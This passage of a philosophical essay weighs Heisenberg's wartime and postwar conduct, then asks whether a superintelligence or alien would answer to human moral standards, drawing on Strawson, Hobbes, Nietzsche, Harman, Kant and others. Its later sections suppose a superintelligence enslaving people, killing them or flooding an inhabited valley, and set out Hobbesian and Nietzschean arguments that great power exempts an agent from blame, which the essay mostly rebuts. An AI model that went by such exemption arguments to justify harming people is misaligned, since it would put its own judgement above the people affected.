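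Cassidy doubts that moral questions brought Heisenberg to Copenhagen. He found no sign in any other wartime source that the ethics of fission research particularly worried Heisenberg. Heisenberg could have consulted Planck or the physicist Max von Laue about it in Berlin, but there is no indication that he did. Cassidy thinks Heisenberg wanted to persuade Bohr that a German victory would not be so bad, and to have him discourage Allied scientists from building a bomb. Eckert, in *Cassidy's Heisenberg*, accepts the first motive but finds the second speculative. He thinks a famous German visiting an occupied country to argue for German leadership of Europe was enough to dismay Bohr.

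Eckert's caution seems right, and a judge does not need the second motive anyway. Bohr's memory of Heisenberg's remarks about German victory resembles what the Dutch colleague reported two years later, in a different occupied country. Either account might be inaccurate, but together they make it likely that Heisenberg said such things to people living under German occupation. A judge can see why that was offensive without knowing how a bomb works.

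### The critical mass

One dispute, over how much uranium Heisenberg thought a bomb needed, does require some physics. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can power a bomb, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that sustains the reaction. If Heisenberg believed it was several tons, he had a technical reason to think a bomb hopeless, but if he knew it was kilograms, his failure to press for one looks more like a choice.

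On the evening of 6 August 1945, at Farm Hall, Heisenberg explained to Hahn how he would estimate the amount of uranium a bomb needed. He assumed that an explosion required about 10^24 neutrons. If one neutron becomes two and the number keeps doubling, it reaches that total in about 80 steps, because 2^80 is roughly 10^24. He supposed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and sets off in a random direction after each. After *n* steps, a neutron's typical distance from its starting point is √*n* times the length of one step, which here gives √80 × 6, or about 54 centimetres. He took this as the radius of the lump and said it would weigh about a ton, but a uranium sphere of that size would weigh about twelve tons.

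The larger mistake is in Heisenberg's method, which requires the lump to be big enough to hold a neutron's whole line of descendants through all 80 steps. A chain reaction grows as long as each generation of neutrons produces more than enough new ones to replace those that escape or get absorbed, and this can happen in a far smaller lump.

Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would be enough, and Heisenberg would not commit himself. About a week later, Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture using a better method, which brought the answer down to kilograms.

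Physicists and historians have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Powers concluded that Heisenberg had known the right order of magnitude for years and kept it from officials. Rose thought Heisenberg had never understood the problem until the news from Hiroshima forced him to rethink it. The American Institute of Physics says he thought a bomb would take tons of uranium, but it also describes a view less critical of him as a physicist. On this view, the correct calculation was far from obvious, and no German scientist gave it much attention because producing even a few kilograms of pure uranium-235 would have required an enormous wartime industrial effort.

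This last explanation fits the recordings best. Rose's view that Heisenberg had always believed a bomb would need tons of uranium is hard to reconcile with Hahn's memory of him saying 50 kilograms. The clumsy estimate counts against Powers's view, since Heisenberg had no obvious reason to fake ignorance in front of a friend. He does not seem to have been performing for hidden listeners either, because a month earlier he had laughed at the suggestion that the British might have installed microphones. But he was tired and shocked that evening, so his arithmetic is weak evidence of what he believed in 1942.

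Readers who don't know physics have to rely on people who do to learn that Heisenberg's first method of calculating the critical mass was wrong, and how easily a good theorist could have found the right one. They don't have to accept everything those experts conclude about Heisenberg. Once the error has been explained, anyone can ask whether it makes sense that he would hide what he knew from Hahn. The calculation matters to whether he deserves credit for refusing Hitler a bomb, but it has no bearing on what he told the Dutch.

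### Was he answerable, and by what standard?

Heisenberg was able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Walker found wartime letters in which Heisenberg was troubled by his compromises with the regime. In 1943, after a Dutch physicist asked for his help, Heisenberg sent the authorities a letter pleading for Goudsmit's mother and father, whom the Germans were about to deport to a camp. The letter did not save them, but Walker thinks writing it was very dangerous, even for a man in Heisenberg's position. Heisenberg never mentioned the letter in his long quarrel with Goudsmit after the war.

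The letter also shows that Heisenberg knew the regime was sending people to concentration camps, since in it he pleaded for two people who faced one. He may not have known about the gas chambers, but when he travelled to the Netherlands that October, he could not have believed the occupation was an ordinary one.

Heisenberg's critics can base most of their case on moral views he expressed himself. In April 1948 he wrote to his friend, the mathematician Bartel van der Waerden, that he would have considered it a crime to make atomic bombs for Hitler. He also told Goudsmit that he and his colleagues had understood how terrible the consequences of a Nazi victory in Europe would be.

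Patriotic Germans in Heisenberg's circle thought they could work for Germany's victory without working for Hitler's. Walker writes, however, that few Germans at the time clearly distinguished the regime's known aims from the nation's, and that people like Heisenberg relied on the distinction mainly after the war. If Heisenberg sincerely believed in it in 1941, he is somewhat less to blame. That does not make the distinction a good one, because a German victory would have left Hitler in control of the army and most of Europe, with only a vague hope that someone would remove him.

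### Which acts were wrong, and what excuses them

Staying in Germany after 1933 was not wrong in itself. People may remain in their country under a terrible government, and some who stayed did much good. Heisenberg believed that if he survived until the regime fell, decent German science would survive with him. Cassidy calls this belief misguided, and it probably was, but a bad plan for saving physics is not a moral offence. His appeal to Himmler to call off the SS attack on him is also easy to defend, since fear for himself and his family would have excused much worse. An SS newspaper had threatened him with a camp, and he had a wife and, by the time Himmler cleared him, infant twins.

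The uranium work is the hardest part to judge. The army ordered Heisenberg to Berlin in September 1939, and von Laue, who opposed the Nazis more openly than Heisenberg did, insisted after the war that openly refusing war work would have had catastrophic personal consequences. Von Laue also argued that pretending to comply let physicists shield younger colleagues from the war and sometimes keep political suspects out of the camps. But Seitz (2002) holds that Heisenberg accomplished essentially nothing in this way, except perhaps to keep a small group of scientists out of the army.

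These excuses apply to his taking part, but much less to how energetically he did so. No threat forced him to send the army a survey within three months, or to seek a leading post in Berlin at the height of the war. He later recalled that from September 1941 the physicists saw "an open road ahead of us, leading to the atomic bomb". If he remembered correctly, for some months he was advancing a project that he thought could give Hitler a nuclear weapon. That was wrong, and his hope of saving German physics did not justify the risk.

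Heisenberg also remembered saying in 1939 that he expected the war to be over long before anyone built a bomb. If he went on believing this, he may have thought the project harmless, which would reduce the blame. The two memories do not fit together easily, though a person can think a thing possible in principle and still not expect to see it. He was taking the possibility seriously by 1 October 1941, a little over a week after he had seen Bohr, when he wrote in a letter that people might one day find they had the power to destroy the earth completely. After 1942, when the Germans had concluded that they could not build a bomb before the war ended, his reactor research was a much smaller wrong, if it was one at all.

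In her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish philosopher who had fled Germany in 1933, discusses someone who is told at gunpoint to kill a friend or die. Following the writer Mary McCarthy, she says that the gunman is tempting his victim, and she adds that mortal danger may legally excuse a crime without morally justifying it. In this report's terms, fear can reduce Heisenberg's blame for working on uranium, but it cannot make the work right. Fear reduces his blame only if refusing would really have led to what he feared, and the evidence for that is much better for some of his acts than for others.

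The defence of Heisenberg is weakest for the propaganda trips, which are the clearest wrong on the record. Cassidy's evidence suggests that Heisenberg regarded permission to travel as a favour. Perhaps he could not have refused every invitation, and he and others later said that he had eased working conditions for some physicists in the occupied countries. But he could still have kept to lecturing on cosmic rays. If the reports are accurate, he told people whose neighbours the Germans were deporting that German rule was the lesser evil. Arendt points out in her essay that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they have chosen an evil. Heisenberg had feared Soviet rule since he saw revolution in Bavaria as a teenager, which makes his opinion easier to understand but hardly excuses offering it to the Dutch in 1943.

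He also misled people after the war, when he no longer had the Gestapo to fear. Walker compared the draft of Heisenberg's 1946 article with the published version. The draft stated that a working reactor could produce material for nuclear explosives. The published text was vaguer, apparently because a colleague found the passage too explicit, and it added that nobody had discussed how to produce the material in practice. Readers could take this lack of discussion as deliberate restraint. Heisenberg also attributed the decision not to expand the project to the meeting with Speer, in which he had played a large part, but the army had already made that decision.

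Heisenberg was also unfair to Walther Bothe. Bothe had measured how neutrons behave in graphite, one of the materials that could have slowed them down in a reactor, and had concluded that it would not work. In his draft, Heisenberg blamed this mistake for holding back the whole project. But another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had shown that impurities caused the poor result. Army Ordnance knew this and chose heavy water instead because sufficiently pure graphite would have cost too much. Bothe protested and Heisenberg changed the wording, but the story kept circulating and Bothe became the scapegoat. Someone who lacked the physics to find the impurities could still see, from Hanle's report and the army's reasons, that Heisenberg should not have blamed Bothe.

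Some of Heisenberg's behaviour deserves praise. He declined to sign a declaration of support for Hitler in 1934, and he publicly criticised the anti-Einstein "German physics" movement when that was dangerous. His letter in support of Goudsmit's parents was also brave. These acts do not make up for his lectures in occupied countries, but they are strong evidence that he had a conscience.

No one knows whether Heisenberg would have built a bomb for Hitler if he had been able to. Goudsmit and van der Waerden argued about this in 1948 without settling it, but they agreed that nobody should condemn a man for what he might have done in a different situation. That seems right as a rule for judging acts. The question is harder to set aside when judging his whole character, so that judgement will probably have to remain incomplete. His reasons for visiting Bohr are also uncertain. Michael Frayn, whose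 play *Copenhagen* revived the controversy, observed in The New York Review of Books that Bohr's letter mostly confirmed commentators in the views they already held.

### Who are you to judge?

People often defend Heisenberg by saying that his critics never had to choose between their work and their safety under a dictatorship, and that many of them might have done worse.

Arendt had met the same objection in the uproar over her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She replied that if only people who were present could judge, courts could not administer justice and nobody could write history. The objection does contain good advice. Critics who were not there have to find out what Heisenberg could have known and had reason to fear, and should be slow to assume they would have been braver.

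Some of Heisenberg's critics had lived in Nazi Germany themselves. Van der Waerden, a friend and for many years his colleague at Leipzig, stayed at the university through the war and afterwards called himself Heisenberg's "lawyer". Yet he asked Heisenberg whether he had considered his responsibility when telling high-ranking officials about nuclear explosives. He also told Heisenberg that he believed a man could deal with the SS without compromising himself, but that he understood why others disagreed.

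Von Laue raised nearly the opposite objection after Philip Morrison, an American physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, wrote in a review of *Alsos* that German scientists had worked for the "cause of Himmler and Auschwitz". Von Laue answered that neither Morrison nor Goudsmit, who had lost close relatives in the camps, could judge without bias. Grief can distort a person's view, and Walker thinks Goudsmit was no longer completely objective about Germany. But if critics who were far away know too little to judge, and those whose families the regime murdered are too biased, hardly anyone is left to judge German scientists except other German scientists, who had their own reasons to be lenient. Von Laue himself had helped oversee the fission work as acting director of the Berlin institute.

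Arendt's essay also bears directly on the idea that judging takes a superior mind. She thought the few Germans who refused to take part in public life under the Nazis had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, and had decided that they could not. In her view this set them apart, rather than great intelligence or sophistication about ethics. Many highly educated people had exchanged one set of values for another almost overnight. Her explanation is a philosopher's interpretation and not a survey, so it isn't proof, but it does make it less surprising that a clerk might have seen more clearly than a Nobel laureate what he should not do.

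The other retort is that the Allied scientists were in no position to judge him. Morrison and his colleagues had built the bomb, and their government had dropped it on two cities. Walker believes Morrison and others in America were right to hear a claim of moral superiority in what the Germans were saying. Gottstein (2001) denies that Heisenberg claimed to be morally superior, and says he was simply relieved that fate had spared him from building a bomb. Either way, the comparison with the Allied scientists helps Heisenberg only if the Germans held back out of conscience, and the evidence for that is poor.

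Morrison blamed the German scientists for the cause they worked for, which he found unforgivable, and not for doing military research. He accepted that they, like him, had worked for their military as well as circumstances allowed. Helping to build a bomb against Hitler does not obviously make him a hypocrite for criticising people who worked towards a German victory. Someone who thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was a great crime may still feel that Morrison should have been quieter. If so, he has less standing to blame the German scientists, but their conduct is no better or worse. Most of Heisenberg's critics today have never worked on a weapon, so the charge of hypocrisy does not apply to them.

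Heisenberg replied to the people who judged him from a distance in a letter to van der Waerden of April 1948. He wrote that his friends in the West did not want to understand that in times like those in wartime Germany, hardly anyone can avoid committing crimes or supporting them by doing nothing. He was probably right, and his critics should consider this when they decide how much to blame him for working on uranium under orders. It is a much weaker defence of what he reportedly told the Dutch, because he could have done better by saying nothing.

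## Deciding whether a superior agent answers to human moral standards

Heisenberg had expressed many of the relevant moral views himself, so his critics hardly needed to argue about whether he was morally answerable or by what standard to judge him. A visiting alien or a superintelligence, however, might recognise no moral reasons at all. Anyone who wants to criticise it has to show that moral demands apply to it and that the demands humans make are the right ones.

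### What exempts an agent from blame

In 1379 a court in Burgundy tried a herd of pigs for killing a boy. Three sows were executed and the rest were pardoned. Almost everyone today would think it a mistake to treat the pigs as answerable. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives the best-known account of what kind of mistake this is.

Strawson's subject was whether blame could survive if determinism were true, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. Much of the lecture, though, describes when people blame each other and when they stop. He starts from how much people care about the attitudes that others' actions reveal. If someone treads on a man's hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but he will resent the contempt far more. Strawson thinks resentment and indignation express a demand that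 people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

Some pleas remove resentment but leave the demand for goodwill in place. If a man "didn't realise" or "had no alternative", others still expect goodwill from him. Other pleas, which philosophers now call exemptions, suspend that demand, as when someone points out that the offender is only a child or is severely deranged. Strawson says that civilised people then take an "objective attitude" to the offender, seeing him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. They may pity or fear him, but they don't resent him.

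Every exemption Strawson describes rests on immaturity or on something that has gone wrong. The person may be deluded, act from unconscious purposes, or lack a moral sense and so never feel bound, guilty or remorseful. Strawson does not list greater intelligence as a ground for exemption. He also says that parents treat a young child partly as someone to train and partly as someone to reason with, and that the balance keeps shifting "in one direction", toward reasoning, as the child grows. An agent that became exempt again at a much higher level of intelligence would have to lose some capacity as its intelligence grew.

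Strawson says that people suspend blame when someone's behaviour is "unintelligible to us", by which he means behaviour that makes sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, such as a compulsion. A superintelligence could easily baffle everyone without being unintelligible in this sense. Parents who take out a mortgage baffle their three-year-old, but they are still answerable for it. Strawson also mentions beings "far above" our common humanity, but his example is a saint, presumably someone who demands a great deal of himself and nothing of others. A saint gives people little cause for complaint, but he would be answerable if he did give them cause.

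### Minds without a moral sense

A superintelligence could still be exempt for the ordinary reason that it lacks a capacity it would need to be answerable. Suppose a machine predicts better than any human which of its acts people will call cruel, but never treats the cruelty as a reason to stop. If it cannot treat suffering as a reason, whatever anyone tells it, then it is not answerable, and blaming it makes about as much sense as punishing a pig for a crime. If it can but doesn't bother, it is answerable in the same way as a callous person. The two kinds of machine might be hard to tell apart, because they could behave identically for years. Philosophers have a similar difficulty with amoralists, people who seem to understand morality without caring about it.

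It is less clear that a lack of feelings would exempt a machine. Guilt and remorse are central to Strawson's account, so on his view it is doubtful whether we could properly blame a mind that felt nothing. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts instead from the two capacities in Rawls's idea of moral personality, which are the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. It argues that neither requires sentience, meaning experiences that feel good or bad, so a machine without feelings could in principle be a person.

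Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think present AI systems have these capacities, and they expect future ones to have them only if designers deliberately build them in. They also think roughly human competence would be enough. So a superintelligence might lack a sense of justice that a much less intelligent machine has.

Even if an agent is exempt from blame, its victims can still call the harm it does bad and resist it. Strawson remarks that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can fight him and even negotiate with him, but you cannot quarrel or reason with him. A tiger that eats a villager has not behaved wickedly, but the death is still bad regardless of what the tiger understands, and the other villagers may shoot the tiger. Likewise, if a superintelligence were killing people, they could call that terrible and try to stop it before anyone had worked out whether it was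 morally answerable.

### Hobbes and Nietzsche on greatness

Thomas Hobbes thought that enough power puts an agent beyond complaint. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that God's right to rule people and make them suffer comes from "irresistible power", not from having created them or been kind to them. Without government, Hobbes thinks, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People give this right up because nobody is strong enough to enforce it and trying would get them killed. Hobbes says a man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and neither did God.

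Hobbes applies this to Job, whom God afflicts although Job has done nothing to deserve it. When Job complains, God asks where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes thinks this appeal to power is a proper answer.

Intelligence matters to this exemption only as a route to power, and the exemption would end if someone found a way to shut the agent down. It is also a limited privilege, because a "right" here is only a liberty, the absence of any obligation to hold back. Hobbes thinks that nothing is unjust where there is no common power to make law, so the weak begin with the same liberty as the strong. By this reasoning, neither a superintelligence that enslaves humans nor humans who blow up its power stations act unjustly. Hobbes did think that people's weakness obliges them to obey God, but they would have the same obligation to a superintelligence only while resistance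 was hopeless.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected in his *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* that if power made people just, the powerful would be just in proportion to their power, and experience shows that they aren't. Hobbes could reply that only irresistible power makes its holder just, and that no human has such power. But it is hard to see why irresistible power would make its holder just if lesser degrees of power do not.

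In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche says that a single morality for everyone harms exceptional people, whom he calls higher men. He describes a noble morality in which people have duties only to their equals and may treat those of lower rank as they see fit. The higher men he admired, such as Goethe, were great creators and not just very clever. He feared that pity, modesty and a belief in equality would ruin them. He may have been right about the psychological effect, which would give higher men a reason to reject the common morality. But the people they wronged would still have grounds for complaint. Even if honesty had made *Faust* worse, a copyist whom Goethe cheated could still have complained of being cheated.

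Nietzsche has a better argument in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), where he compares the weak and the strong to lambs and birds of prey. Lambs naturally dislike the birds, he says, but that is no reason to blame the birds for carrying off lambs, because the strong cannot help using their strength.

Eagles can't be blamed for eating lambs because an eagle can't consider the lamb's interests and decide to go hungry. This is the familiar exemption for a missing capacity, and it doesn't cover a superior agent that can consider and decide. Nietzsche would answer that nobody, eagle or human, has a self behind the deed that could have held it back. But then nobody is to blame for anything, and the great have no special exemption.

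### Post-persons and what they would owe

More recently, philosophers have argued about post-persons, hypothetical beings with a higher moral status than persons, so that harming one would be harder to justify than harming a human. Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), doubted that improving people's minds would produce such beings. He thought of personhood as a threshold, so that anyone with the capacities it requires has full moral status, and having more of those capacities does not raise that status.

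Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), asked why, if a threshold of moral status separates people from animals, there should not be another above ours. Nicholas Agar (2013) argued by induction that there probably is one. Moral status rises from rocks to sentient animals and again from animals to persons, so he expected it could rise once more. He concluded that creating post-persons, beings above that further threshold, would be wrong because it might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for the post-persons' benefit. Thomas Douglas (2013) also rejected Buchanan's argument but was less alarmed. He thought ordinary people might lose some protection from harm without the overall distribution of protection getting worse, since the new beings would have more of it.

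*Superhuman Moral Standing* (Eric Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes several ways a being might have greater moral standing than a human. It might have vastly more of whatever gives humans their standing, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and work. It might have some capacity that humans can no more conceive of than a sea turtle can understand cryptocurrency. Or it might be hard to count, like a "fission-fusion monster" that splits into a hundred copies and later merges again.

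Schwitzgebel sees a problem with the idea that more rationality brings more moral standing. Nobody normally says that more rational people deserve more moral consideration. If moral standing depends only on reaching some threshold of rationality, superhumans would have the same standing as humans, however far they exceeded it.

All of this concerns what others would owe a superior being. Even if they owed it much more, it would not follow that it owed them any less. People owe a newborn baby a lot and the baby owes them nothing, but only because it cannot yet recognise a duty. That exemption does not cover a superior agent that understands duties. If anything, extra ability adds duties, since a strong swimmer who watches a child drown is more to blame than a bystander who can't swim.

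Higher status could still change which of the agent's acts were wrong. If a post-person's life counted for more, it might be right to save the post-person before a human, or even, as Agar feared, to sacrifice the human. But the agent would need to show that this justification applied in each case. Most people think a human life counts for more than a dog's, and they still think it is wrong to set fire to a dog.

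A difference in ability can also change what the same duty requires. A driver with reactions fifty times faster than other people's could perhaps drive safely at a speed that would be reckless for them, although the rule against endangering people would apply to everyone. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect something similar of artificial persons, which would have the same moral status as humans. Humans and machines would still owe each other different things, partly because they need different things to continue existing and have different reasons to cooperate. This is the most sensible version of the claim that a superior agent has its own standard, and it does not permit the agent to ignore people's interests.

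### Harman's visitors from space

A much more radical version is possible if the agent shares no moral commitments with humans. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), imagines intelligent visitors from space who care nothing for human life or happiness, so the fact that an action would hurt a human gives them no reason to avoid it. Humans might understand the visitors' values perfectly well, whereas Faggella expects those of future machines to be incomprehensible. Harman thinks people would resist the visitors and call them terrible enemies, but that it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt humans or that it would be wrong of them to attack.

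The oddity comes from what Harman calls inner judgements. These are judgements that somebody ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He thinks that an inner judgement implies that the agent has reasons to act in a certain way, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He also thinks that an agent's reasons have to come from its own goals, desires or intentions. This leads him to treat the moral "ought" as a relation with four places:

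Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

Here *A* is the agent, *D* is a type of act, *C* is the set of considerations that bear on the case, and *M* is a set of motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given *A*'s attitudes *M* and the considerations *C*, *D* is the course of action supported by the best reasons. In an ordinary moral judgement, the speaker, the audience and the agent all share *M*.

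Harman also hypothesizes that *M* consists of intentions to keep an agreement, usually an unspoken one, on the understanding that others intend to keep it too. He compares asking whether an act is wrong, apart from any agreement, to asking whether a dog is large without saying what it is being compared with, since the same dog can be large for a chihuahua but small for a dog. The visitors have no agreement with humans, so the human "ought" does not apply to them.

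Harman applies this only to inner judgements. He allows people to say that the visitors' attack is terrible, that it ought not to happen, and even that it is wrong as an event. Similarly, he thinks it sounds odd to say that it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews, but not odd to say that what Hitler did was wrong or that Hitler was evil. He thinks the first judgement sounds odd because moral considerations had no hold on Hitler, not because of the scale of the crime. Someone with a favourable view of Stalin might believe that he dreaded killing millions of people and did it only because he thought the alternative was worse. If Stalin was like that, people could say that it was wrong of him to go ahead, because moral considerations had some hold on him.

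Harman also reports the philosopher Thomas Nagel's observation that people don't say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people merely because the deaths were terrible, but they might say so if the authorities had failed to plan an evacuation. If moral reasons cannot motivate a superintelligence, saying that it ought not to have caused harm may likewise be a judgment of the people who built it.

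In *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), the philosopher Loren Lomasky argues that Harman has mistaken a pointless remark for a meaningless one. He discusses another of Harman's examples, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who respects nobody outside the "family" and has orders to kill a bank manager. Lomasky contrasts him with a station wagon that has hit a pedestrian, and with a man whose brain damage prevents him from seeing that he is frightening a child by stroking its hair. Lomasky thinks it makes no sense to tell the car or the man that they did wrong, but the gangster understands what people are asking of him and rejects it.

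If someone told the gangster that he ought to get on with killing Ortcutt, he would agree. Lomasky infers that it must also make sense to say he ought not to kill Ortcutt, since this denies a meaningful claim. This step is weaker than it looks, because the strict denial is only that he has no obligation to kill Ortcutt. Lomasky's point about third parties is more convincing. A scrupulous person might hate murder but also think people should keep their promises, and know that the gangster has agreed to a contract. Telling this person that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt would be meaningful and useful. A similar judgement about Harman's visitors would be useful to humans deciding whether to help them, even if the visitors cared little about it.

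Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, describes class discussions of a similar case, in which the Martians are also invulnerable to every human weapon. Some students say it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people, while others insist it would be. When Harman reminds the second group that the Martians have no reason whatsoever to hold back, some concede. Others answer that they thought he meant no reason of self-interest, and that they can't see how the Martians could lack a moral reason.

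Harman offers the Martian example as a test of who is a relativist. He stipulates that the Martians have no reason of any kind to spare people. Someone who believes that pain is a reason for anyone able to understand it will think such Martians are impossible. The example can't settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about whether such Martians could exist.

Harman uses bargaining to explain why people take the duty not to harm others more seriously than the duty to help them. He argues that everyone gains from a general ban on harm, while the rich and strong would lose from a strict duty to help. Lomasky reports Christopher New's objection that a strong but poor man has little to gain from the ban, since he could otherwise rob someone weak and rich. The invulnerable Martians are the extreme case, because no bargain with humans would protect them from anything. If moral demands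 depend on such a bargain, they don't bind the agents from whom people most need protection. This awkward consequence brings Harman close to Hobbes.

### What other moral theories let a critic say

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can therefore say that the visitors are wrong to hurt people for no good reason, whether or not the visitors care. This standard applies to humans and visitors alike, as arithmetic does, so it is not strictly a human one. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), the AI researcher known as davidad defends a view of this kind, in which the best people in history came closer than most to goodness but do not define it. The other participant replies that neither humans nor machines have yet discovered such a standard. A critic who accepts realism must still work out which moral claims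 are true, and a superior agent might be better at this.

Realists also have to explain how the visitors could have a reason they don't feel. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man has a strong reason to choose the mild pain, whatever he wants. Harman could reply that the man is only being inconsistent, since he cares about pain on the other six days of the week. But if Parfit is right, not all reasons come from desires, and the visitors' indifference doesn't show that they have no reason to spare people.

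Kant thought that moral duties bind every rational being. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, he says that the command not to lie applies to other rational beings as well as humans. A Kantian can therefore say that the visitors are violating a principle to which their own reason commits them.

In his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), Kant speculated that inhabitants of the planets nearest the sun might be too sunk in matter to be responsible for their acts, while those on Jupiter and Saturn might be too wise to sin. On this view, a being's wrongdoing can be excused because its nature is too low, but not because its nature is too high. Kant says something similar about God in the *Groundwork*, where he argues that "ought" is out of place for a perfectly good will because such a will already does what the moral law requires. The law still applies to it. An agent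 that tortures people can't use this argument to escape criticism, because it isn't doing what the law requires.

The Kantian view depends on the claim that reason alone can give an agent moral motives. Harman openly assumes that it can't. Kantians have offered many arguments that it can, but none has persuaded most of their opponents. A superintelligence also might not be a rational being in Kant's sense. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence would cover an agent that was superb at getting what it wanted but couldn't ask whether anyone else could adopt its policy. A Kantian should probably say that such an agent is extremely dangerous but not answerable to moral standards.

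Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses the speaker's attitude or commitment rather than describing a fact independent of such commitments. An expressivist can still condemn the visitors by her own values, whether or not they share those values. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn argued that someone who says it would be right to kick dogs if people felt differently about it has a bad attitude to dogs, because their pain makes kicking them wrong. Similarly, an expressivist can say that it would be wrong for the visitors to hurt people even if everyone in the galaxy approved.

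She makes her demand of the visitors as well as of her neighbours, so she would reject what Harman, in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), calls normative moral relativism, the view that different agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. Even Harman suggests that a relativist might introduce a "projectivist" way of speaking, assessing everyone's moral claims from within his own moral framework.

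The expressivist can't offer a proof that the visitors must accept. Russell Blackford, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses the philosopher Shaun Nichols's example of rational Martians who don't condemn torturing puppies because they lack human emotions. Nichols concludes that human condemnation of it is justified only relative to creatures with emotions like ours. An expressivist can agree that the Martians have made no intellectual mistake and still say, without qualification, that they should leave the puppies alone. A critic who wants a verdict that any intelligent being would be irrational to reject needs a theory like Kant's to be correct. People don't usually demand that much before they call a human torturer's conduct wrong.

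### Humans and pigs

Humans kill well over a billion pigs a year, mostly for meat they could do without, and people who defend this often mention that pigs are less intelligent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that hardly anyone denies pigs are sentient, "but it doesn't do them much good". If humans complained about how a superior agent treated them, it could cite how they treat pigs. If greater intelligence permits people to treat pigs this way, it would seem to permit the agent to treat people the same way.

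This may damage a critic's standing to blame. If a man who eats bacon every morning protests that the strong may not use the weak for small gains, Todd would suspect that he is not really committed to that norm. But standing belongs to individuals, not to humanity as a whole, so a woman who has spent years campaigning against factory farms keeps hers, and so does a four-year-old.

The charge is harder to escape when it is framed as a demand for consistency. Anyone who thinks that greater intelligence is enough to permit killing for minor benefits must accept that the superior agent is permitted to kill them for minor benefits too. They can give up the principle, or they can say that the relevant difference is not exactly intelligence. Perhaps pigs lack the ability to recognise moral reasons, which humans have, and a superintelligence would only be better at what humans can already do. Howells-Whitaker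 and Lazar similarly ground human dignity in higher faculties such as moral reasoning, rather than in "the qualities we share with shrimp".

That is a respectable reply, but it brings back McMahan's question, because the agent may claim to have crossed a further threshold. The reply also creates a problem about humans with severe cognitive disabilities. Schwitzgebel notes that if they fall below the threshold, their full moral status must have a more complicated basis, such as belonging to humanity. Jeremy Bentham avoided both difficulties by asking only whether a creature can suffer. His test protects humans from the agent, however clever it is, just as it protects pigs from humans.

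A reader of Schwitzgebel's post appealed to self-defence instead. The reader argued that people think they may kill wolves or mosquitoes that threaten them, and would think the same about cows that became brilliant inventors and plotted an uprising. By the same reasoning, they could resist hostile aliens or a threatening superintelligence. This gives humans a good reason to fight back that doesn't depend on anyone's rank, but it does little to justify eating farmed pigs, which pose hardly any threat to people.

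Human hypocrisy doesn't justify the agent's conduct, whatever the critic decides about pigs. If killing less intelligent creatures for small gains is wrong, then humans wrong pigs and the agent wrongs humans. If it is permissible, the reason must be something other than the fact that humans do it. The agent can use the comparison to ask humans why they object, but it can't accuse them of cruelty to pigs and then claim that treating humans the same way is fine. If it means the accusation, it can recognise a moral reason, unlike the sows in Burgundy.

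## Whether greater intelligence makes good conduct more likely

Suppose a superintelligence gives the four thousand people living in a valley a week to leave, then dams a river and floods the valley. Most onlookers think this was wrong. But if more intelligent agents tend to behave better, the superintelligence's choice to flood the valley is some evidence that flooding it was right. The onlookers would have to weigh that evidence against their own impression.

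How much weight it deserves depends on how often the agent acts wrongly. Take a fairly good critic, who condemns 90 per cent of wrong acts but also, by mistake, 10 per cent of right ones. If *w* is the share of the agent's acts that are wrong, the chance that an act she condemns really is wrong is

0.9*w* / (0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*))

If a critic correctly judges 90 per cent of right acts and 90 per cent of wrong ones, and half of the agent's acts are wrong, then 90 per cent of the acts she condemns are in fact wrong. If only one in a hundred of its acts is wrong, the figure falls to about 8 per cent, although her judgement is just as accurate. These numbers are invented, and she would presumably make far fewer mistakes about a massacre than about a dam. Still, a critic with good reason to think that an agent nearly always acts well should be slower to condemn it. The agent's intelligence may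 or may not give her such a reason.

### Scientists and philosophers under the Nazis

Aaronson thinks it would give her some reason. He credits education with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery, and he treats the Second World War as an enormous test of whether intelligence and goals are independent. In his telling, first-rate minds such as Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert found Nazism contemptible, while the professors who embraced it were mostly second-raters who resented them. He allows a few exceptions, such as Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan, another founder of quantum mechanics. He also thinks the Allies won partly because the more moral side attracted cleverer people.

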